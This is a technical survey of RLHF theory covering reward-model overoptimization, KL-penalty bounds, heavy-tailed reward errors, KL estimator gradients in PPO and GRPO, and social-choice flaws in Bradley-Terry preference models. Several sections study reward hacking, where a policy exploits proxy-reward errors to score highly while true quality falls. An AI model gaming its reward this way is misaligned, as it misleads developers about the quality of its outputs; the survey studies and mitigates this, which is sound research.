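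Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They chose the PPO formula from several candidates, and it cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

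Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model trained on comparisons that favoured longer answers may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random error alone cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

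DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard for DPO and related methods. The PPO formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the data do not distinguish between those two.

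### Why gains grow with the square root of KL

The closed form offers an explanation for the square root. J_β(π) can never exceed β log Z(x). Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then β log Z(x) = μ + σ²/(2β), so a policy with divergence K satisfies

E_π[r] − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives

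E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

The optimal policy attains this limit. A divergence of 2 nats raises reward by at most two standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes 8 nats. Approximately normal scores would therefore explain the regularity that Korbak and colleagues could not, at least for policies near the optimum.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, apply the same inequality to the true reward and add a limit from the data. Their model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent and normal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

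σ√( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Divergence beyond roughly log(pM) therefore cannot raise this limit, so the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, so they could apply the e^{r/β} reweighting directly instead of approximating it with PPO. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n sampling and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

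The results clearly show diminishing returns from more comparisons. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The experiments involved no human labels and no policy training.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL penalties. At a given divergence from the starting policy, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was much like that of stopping the run early, because the policy settled at a smaller divergence. The closed form predicts the higher proxy score, since π* has the highest possible proxy score for its divergence, but it implies nothing about the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also slowed the drift in all their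 runs, with or without a penalty.

Later experiments confirm that a penalty can help. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that PPO on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary once the researchers retrained the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses.

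Neither result conflicts with the early-stopping account, because a run without a penalty also drifts further. A fair test would compare policies at equal divergence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared early stopping with a KL penalty more directly, on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Stopping the run when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than training with the penalty.

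Some developers periodically replace π_ref with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds multiply the original probabilities by e^{r/β} k times, so they give the same policy as a single run at β/k. In the A, B and C example, two rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.582 and then to 0.860, the optimum at β = 0.5.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the proxy rewards were indeed roughly equal, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The closed form cannot explain this difference, which the paper attributes to how the optimisation proceeds.

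*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward but does not correct that reward. A common way to improve the reward is to average several reward models, so that the policy gains less from any one model's errors. Liu and colleagues still list the conditions under which optimising a proxy is safe among the field's most important open problems.

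### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can have an enormous false reward even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is tiny. Write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^{−kt} with k > 0. If U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with a mean score above M and a KL divergence below ε.

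The proof takes the responses that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, and let c = 10. The average score above the threshold is 1.5t, so the policy gains about 10/t × 1.5t = 15 points at every threshold.

| Threshold t | Probability under π_ref | New probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
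| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability increased. As t grows, the new probability shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence vanishes. With an exponential tail, e^{−t}, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and the divergence would not vanish. Gaining 10 points would then take at least 7.6 nats.

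The last policy in the table behaves like the reference policy in all but one response in 100,000. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, average true quality can barely change, so the extra 15 points are almost entirely error. For heavy-tailed scores, Z(x) is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the formula for π* does not apply.

The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that PPO will find them. PPO can reinforce only the responses it samples, and it would almost never sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Kwa and colleagues also say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They note that a model with a limited context has finitely many responses, so its scores are bounded and cannot be truly heavy-tailed, though they can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide range.

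The optimal policy does much better if V and X are both light-tailed and independent. The weight e^{(V+X)/β} is the product of e^{V/β} and e^{X/β}, so when V and X are independent, the policy reweights quality exactly as it would if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if V has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as β falls to zero. Independence is essential, and it failed in the example with answer D, which had the largest error and was also the worst answer.

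To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous result for random strings of tokens. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. If these models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause.

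Heavy tails could still appear in future reward models or on unusual prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL and can penalise large probability ratios more heavily. Its experiments use artificially heavy-tailed rewards because common open reward models appear light-tailed.

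Capping the reward is a simpler remedy. In "Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF", a lower cap had much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. But a cap can also distort a correct reward. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped to a fixed range, it would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses.

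## From 2020: estimating the KL penalty from samples

The KL penalty is an average over every response the policy could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, so training has to estimate the penalty from a few samples. The InstructGPT team and its predecessors used the log-ratio of each sampled response as the estimate and subtracted it from the reward. GRPO, introduced in 2024, uses a less noisy estimate and adds it to the loss instead. This combination doesn't give the gradient of the intended penalty.

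### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. Let ψ = π_ref/π_θ be the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a token or response sampled from π_θ. Then

k1 = −log ψ

k2 = ½ (log ψ)²

k3 = ψ − 1 − log ψ

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values vary widely and many are negative, although the divergence never is. k2 is never negative, but its average approximates the divergence well only when the policies are close.

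k3 adds to k1 a term that averages zero, known as a control variate. Under π_θ, the average of ψ is Σ_a π_θ(a) · π_ref(a)/π_θ(a) = Σ_a π_ref(a) = 1, so ψ − 1 averages zero. Any multiple of it would leave the average correct. Schulman chose a multiple of 1 because log ψ ≤ ψ − 1, which means that k3 can't be negative.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true divergence.

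| Estimator | Bias at KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation | Bias at KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At the smaller divergence, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

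Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give a counterexample in which k3 has infinite variance because the sampling distribution is much narrower than the reference, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. In four tests of 10,000 samples each, k1 was always within 1% of the true divergence of 1.13, while k3 ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the variance stays finite, but it can still be very large. For example, if π_ref gives a token a probability of 0.1 and π_θ gives it 0.0001, the ratio ψ is 1,000.

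Another way to reduce noise is to replace part of the sampling with an exact average, a technique called Rao-Blackwellisation. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) propose such an estimator in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-based RLHF subtracts βk1 from each token's reward and treats it as a fixed number, like any other reward. GRPO subtracts βk3 from the objective and differentiates that term with respect to the weights.

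To compare the two placements, let k be any of the estimators and differentiate its average with the product rule:

∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) k(y) = Σ_y k(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇k(y) = E[ k ∇log π_θ ] + E[ ∇k ]

The first term arises because new weights change which responses the policy samples, and the second because they change the estimate for any given response. A penalty in the reward gives only the first term, while one in the loss gives only the second because backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an unbiased estimate of the divergence can therefore have a biased gradient.

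Since ∇ψ = −ψ∇log π_θ, the derivatives are

∇k1 = ∇log π_θ

∇k2 = −log ψ · ∇log π_θ

∇k3 = (1 − ψ) ∇log π_θ

By the baseline proof, ∇k1 averages to zero. Using k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss adds only noise. The gradient of k2 is k1 ∇log π_θ, so using k2 in the loss gives the same average gradient as using k1 in the reward, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

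For k3 in the loss, the average gradient is −Σ_a π_ref(a) ∇log π_θ(a), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the divergence in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the control variate, ψ − 1. Multiplying ψ − 1 by a constant other than 1 would leave the estimated divergence correct on average but multiply the penalty's gradient by that constant.

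### A two-token example

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, while the reference policy gives them 1/3 and 2/3. The policy has a single logit u, and the first token's probability is σ(u), so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to u is 1/3 for the first token and −2/3 for the second.

| Token | Probability | ψ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
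| Second | 1/3 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.231 |

The true divergence is 0.231, which both k1 and k3 match on average. Its gradient is 2/3 × 0.693 × 1/3 + 1/3 × (−0.693) × (−2/3) = 0.308. Each placement gives the following gradients.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.308 | 0 | 0.308 |
| k2 | 0 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| k3 | −0.025 | 0.333 | 0.308 |

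(The k2 row adds up to the true gradient only because both tokens happen to have the same k2. In general its sum is biased.)

A positive gradient means the penalty lowers u and brings the policy back towards the reference. With k3 in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further away. The policy already uses the second token too rarely, yet k3 penalises that token more than the first.

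With k3 in the loss, the gradient has the right sign and nearly the right size when the policies are similar, but its size can be far off when they differ more. The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π_θ by −log ψ, whereas k3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − ψ. For a token that has become 237 times as likely as under π_ref, these factors are 5.5 and 0.996. For the token whose probability fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, they are −6.9 and −999. k3 in the loss therefore does little to restrain tokens that the policy overuses, and it produces a huge update when the policy samples a token that it now rarely produces.

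Using k3 in the loss also leads to a different final policy. Maximising E[r] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π) gives π(y) = βπ_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the intended optimum gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.860, 0.134 and 0.005. With k3 in the loss, they would be 0.783, 0.165 and 0.052, so the policy would give C, the worst answer, about ten times as often.

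### Penalties on later tokens

Code usually computes the estimators one token at a time, which introduces another error if the penalty is in the loss. A token affects the divergence at its own position and also determines which states come next. Tang and Munos write the full gradient as

E[ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Σ_{s≥t} log( π_θ(a_s | s_s) / π_ref(a_s | s_s) ) ]

A token-level loss keeps only the terms with s = t, even if it uses k2. PPO-based RLHF also includes the later terms, because each token's return includes all the penalties that follow it.

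In the tomato example that illustrated the per-token penalty, the divergence between the policy and the reference policy is 0.223 after "Yes". Suppose they agree after "No". The full gradient for the first token's logit is then 0.151, but a token-level loss gives 0.097 because it omits the further penalty that follows "Yes". Liu and colleagues' proof that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward treats the whole response as a single action, so it does not cover this case.

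### The 2025 experiments

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and rewarded correct answers. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted furthest from π_ref for a given reward, as expected if this term imposes no real penalty. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at each level of divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the direction of the KL makes little difference when the policy stays close to π_ref.

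They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model only to minimise its divergence from a 70-billion-parameter model, which started much further away. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss made little progress. Including the effects on later tokens made learning faster still.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four placements of k1 and k3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on MATH, using fresh samples for every update and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

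| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at β = 1 |
| k3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Biased | Stable |

(The paper describes the Qwen run with k1 in the loss at β = 0.1 as stable in one place and unstable in another.)

Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% and 4%. In a test on Qwen at β = 0.1, putting k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat putting it in the loss alone. This supports the view that the biased gradient caused the weaker results with k3 in the loss.

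Shah and colleagues compared methods at the same β, but the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts under different methods. Larger values of β lowered the scores of both methods, so using k1 in the reward could have scored higher partly because its effective penalty was weaker. Tang and Munos compared policies at equal divergence and found little difference, although at a much smaller β. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) during training, but neither measure explained the gap.

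A more accurate gradient does not guarantee a better model. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again with fresh samples. It averaged 41.4 on mathematics benchmarks without a penalty. With β = 0.5, it averaged 41.8 with k1 in the loss, 31.4 with k3 and 29.6 with k2. k2 kept the policy closest to π_ref, as expected from its gradient, but at this β the penalty held back learning.

### Samples from an older policy

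After the first gradient step on a batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy, so even the averages of k1 and k3 are wrong. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 computed on such tokens estimates neither direction of the KL.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO's penalty lacks a correction for this. The remedy is to multiply k3 by the probability ratio ρ_t, which makes its average correct again at any given state. If the code also differentiates ρ_t, the gradient is

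∇(ρ_t k3) = ρ_t (k3 + 1 − ψ) ∇log π_θ = −ρ_t log ψ · ∇log π_θ

The weight therefore also restores the term that was lost by putting the penalty in the loss, and the troublesome ψ cancels. The weight matters even for fresh samples, where ρ_t equals 1 but its gradient is not zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, adopts this version and attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the unbounded weights of ordinary k3.

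The correction works token by token. It ignores that the older policy wrote the preceding text and that each token affects later penalties. An exact correction for whole responses would bring back the extreme variance of a product of token ratios. In PPO-based RLHF the penalty is part of the advantage, so the clipped objective already multiplies it by ρ_t.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. The gradient of k2 is also biased on old samples, though generally less than the gradients of k1 and k3. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested both k2 and k3 in the loss for diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, and found that k2 was stable while k3 caused gradient spikes. Its method uses the ratio for a whole response, which can be far more extreme than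 the ratio for one token.

Shah and colleagues also tested training in which the model generating responses lags behind the model being updated. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a reasoning task, at β = 0.005 and with three levels of lag. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k1 in the loss, with k3 in the reward, and with no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B on MATH showed the same pattern.

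### Training without the penalty

Most recipes for reasoning models that omit the penalty use checkable rewards, which are harder to overoptimise than a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Shah and colleagues also got their best result without a penalty when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using fresh samples, to predict the inputs and outputs of code.

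Limited memory is another reason to drop the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for science and mathematics problems, removes both the penalty and the reference model because two copies of the model did not fit on its two H100 processors.

Removing a KL term can still cause training to fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end, with error rising during training. That term measured divergence from π_old, so it limited how far the policy moved while the algorithm reused a batch. The result is evidence for controlling the size of each update, but not for keeping a language model close to its original reference policy.

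## From 2022: preferences that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score and treats all raters as one population. It rules out cycles in the underlying preferences and represents inconsistent choices as logistic noise of a fixed size. Real comparisons can violate each of these assumptions. More data does not help, because the fitted scores converge to the wrong values.

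### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A above answer B by 2 points, and the other 40% value B above A by 6. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A then wins this share of the comparisons:

0.6 σ(2) + 0.4 σ(−6) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 0.53

The reward model scores A above B by ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. But B is better on average, since the average value of A relative to B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2. The error arises because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. A gap of 6 already makes a rater choose B 99.8% of the time, so the result would barely change if the minority's preference were ten times as strong.

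Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need the money.

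### The Borda count

If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank them by total wins. This is because each response's expected wins equal its actual wins at the maximum of the likelihood, and a response with a higher score always has more expected wins. Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores give this ranking for any mixture of raters, provided the model can give each response any score.

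The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, about 0.3 above A. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B actually loses to A 60% of the time. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the majority falsely reported that they preferred C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would come first.

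Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters always pick the response they value more, the Borda count averages percentiles instead of values. Each rater contributes the share of all responses that they rank below a given response. A large benefit to a few people therefore has little effect on the count, though so does an extreme dislike.

Scores fitted to pooled comparisons rank responses by average value if the unobserved part of a rater's value has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses, and if some mild further conditions hold. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are.

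### Measuring the disagreement

The 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers mixes careless errors with real differences in values. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to measure the effect of hidden context by giving each response a mean score μ and its own standard deviation s. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

This is Thurstone's 1927 law for uncorrelated impressions. It drops the Bradley-Terry assumption that every comparison is equally noisy, and a response that divides raters gets a large s.

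They tested the model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which half the labels mark the more helpful response and half mark the more harmless one. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but 53% for the two together. The lower combined figure revealed the conflict between the two criteria, even though the model was not given the criterion behind each label.

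The conflict affected how reward models judged responses to prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A version that predicted a probability for each of several possible scores preferred it 32.1% of the time when the team ranked responses by their average score, but 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile of the predicted scores. The percentile method was 66.2% accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The team did not train a chatbot on the scores, so these tests show only which responses the reward models preferred.

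### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, voting rules are evaluated by the axioms they satisfy. Pareto optimality requires a rule to rank one option above another if every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of options form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but fails pairwise majority consistency, as the A, B and C example shows.

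A reward model with limited flexibility can fail both, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Their result covers rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, under the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. In their counterexample, each response has two features. One group of raters values the sum of the features, and the other values the first feature negatively and ignores the second. The table uses a 60:40 split.

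| Answer | Features | Value to 60% | Value to 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of C | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

The groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders, and the best compromise puts all the weight on the first feature. Both groups prefer the near-copy to C, but the near-copy gets a lower reward than C because its first feature is slightly lower. The full construction also adds near-copies of A and B to keep the comparisons balanced. Comparisons between near-copies involve such small differences that they hardly affect the fit.

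Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that more flexible reward models can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their polynomial counterexample needs d(d + 1) + 2 carefully placed responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 10,102 for degree 100. Such cases may therefore be rare in the training data of a large reward model whose layers are all retrained, though neither paper tests this.

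Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparison vectors have equal lengths and are spread evenly over all directions of feature space, though majority consistency can still fail. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the comparisons as given and add a small correction to each response's linear score, just large enough to satisfy the axioms. New responses have no correction, so the method also penalises the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels, the resulting linear reward broke the axioms 16.12% less often than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

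### Cycles and the preference game

Raters' combined preferences can form a cycle even when no individual rater's do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three equally common types of rater. The first always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. Across the population, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, as it does for any evenly balanced cycle.

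Now suppose the types make up 30.3%, 34.85% and 34.85% of the population. Answer 1 gets slightly more wins than the others, so a policy that maximises the score without a KL penalty will always write it, even though raters prefer answer 2 to answer 1 about 65% of the time. The penalty softens this result, because the scores of answers 1 and 2 differ by only about 0.06. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing answer 1 rather than answer 2 by 1.13, but at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 it multiplies them by about 20.

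Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which reads two responses together and predicts how often people prefer y. It can represent cycles because it does not need to give each response a score. They then define a game between two policies, in which each tries to write the response that people prefer:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example with unequal groups, it outputs answers 1 and 2 with probability 34.85% each and answer 3 with probability 30.3%. A small change in the population changes this policy only slightly.

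With a KL penalty on both players, the equilibrium is unique. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy follows from the closed form for KL-penalised rewards, with the win rate in place of the reward. At equilibrium the opponent is the same policy, which gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^{P(y ≻ π*)/β} / Z

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so a single reweighting cannot solve for it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better actions more often but do not always choose the best one.

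Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD to approach this equilibrium. At each step, the policy plays against a blend of itself and π_ref. For a policy that stores a separate probability for every response, they prove that the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T updates. At β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates.

Munos and colleagues also tried a neural version on summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best blend beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for pure self-play and 14.8% for a policy trained only against the initial model, so the choice of opponent clearly mattered. The comparison with RLHF is weaker evidence, because the two methods relied on different learned models, and the researchers say they did not aim to show that either was superior.

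It is unclear how often human judgements of text form cycles. Psychologists have studied cycles in individuals' preferences since at least Amos Tversky's work in 1969. InstructGPT's labels could not have revealed cycles within one labeller's judgements, because they came from rankings, which cannot contain cycles.

### How much average value is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of pooling by comparing the best achievable average value with the average value that a method delivers. The largest possible ratio is the method's distortion. Values lie between 0 and 1, and each rater prefers A to B with probability σ(ζ(u_A − u_B)), where ζ sets how decisive raters are. (The paper calls it β.) If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

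D = (ζ/2) · (1 + e^{−ζ}) / (1 − e^{−ζ})

which is 2.5 at ζ = 5. To see why, suppose 2.5% of raters give one answer a value of 1 and all others 0, while the rest give that answer 0 and the others 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits the comparisons evenly, so the data do not distinguish the special answer. Yet its average value is 2.5 times as high as that of any other. D measures how far the logistic curve bends: it is the slope at zero divided by the average slope between 0 and ζ.

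Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, for any reference policy, KL limit and choice of comparisons. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average value, and converting that win rate into values introduces a factor of D. Without a KL limit, RLHF has a distortion of at most D². For decisive raters, its worst-case distortion is at least about ζ, which is twice the lowest achievable.

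With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in ζ. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which nearly all comparisons involve C. Almost all raters value C at 1, A at 1/ζ and B at 0, while a tiny minority value only B. At ζ = 10, if two raters in 10,000 are in that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does. B therefore gets a higher score than A, although A's average value is 500 times as high. If π_ref almost never writes C, the KL limit restricts the policy to A and B, and it favours B because of the higher score.

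This requires the compared responses to come from a distribution very different from π_ref. Developers often sample them from the fine-tuned model, and Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's exact distortion in that case as an open question.

### Near-certain preferences

If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as the reward gap between them grows towards infinity. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this undermines the KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^{gap/β}, so an infinite gap gives B zero probability, however large the penalty weight β is. The problem is common in small datasets, because a pair with only one label is always unanimous.

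A separate reward model offers some protection because one network has to fit all the pairs, which usually keeps the gaps between its rewards finite. DPO loses this protection, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, and can therefore drive the policy towards a single response.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the win rate itself against a fixed policy, minus the KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts it with DPO's implicit reward, which has no limit and can overwhelm the penalty. Write h for the log-ratio of the preferred response against π_ref minus that of the rejected one. The IPO loss is

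( h − 1/(2β) )²

If a share p of raters prefer A to B, the DPO loss is smallest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by (1/β) ln( p/(1 − p) ). The IPO loss is smallest when the gap is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table shows both gaps at β = 0.1.

| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

The same β restrains the policy more under IPO, even for mild preferences, so the shapes of the two columns matter more than their sizes. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that in a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues, DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

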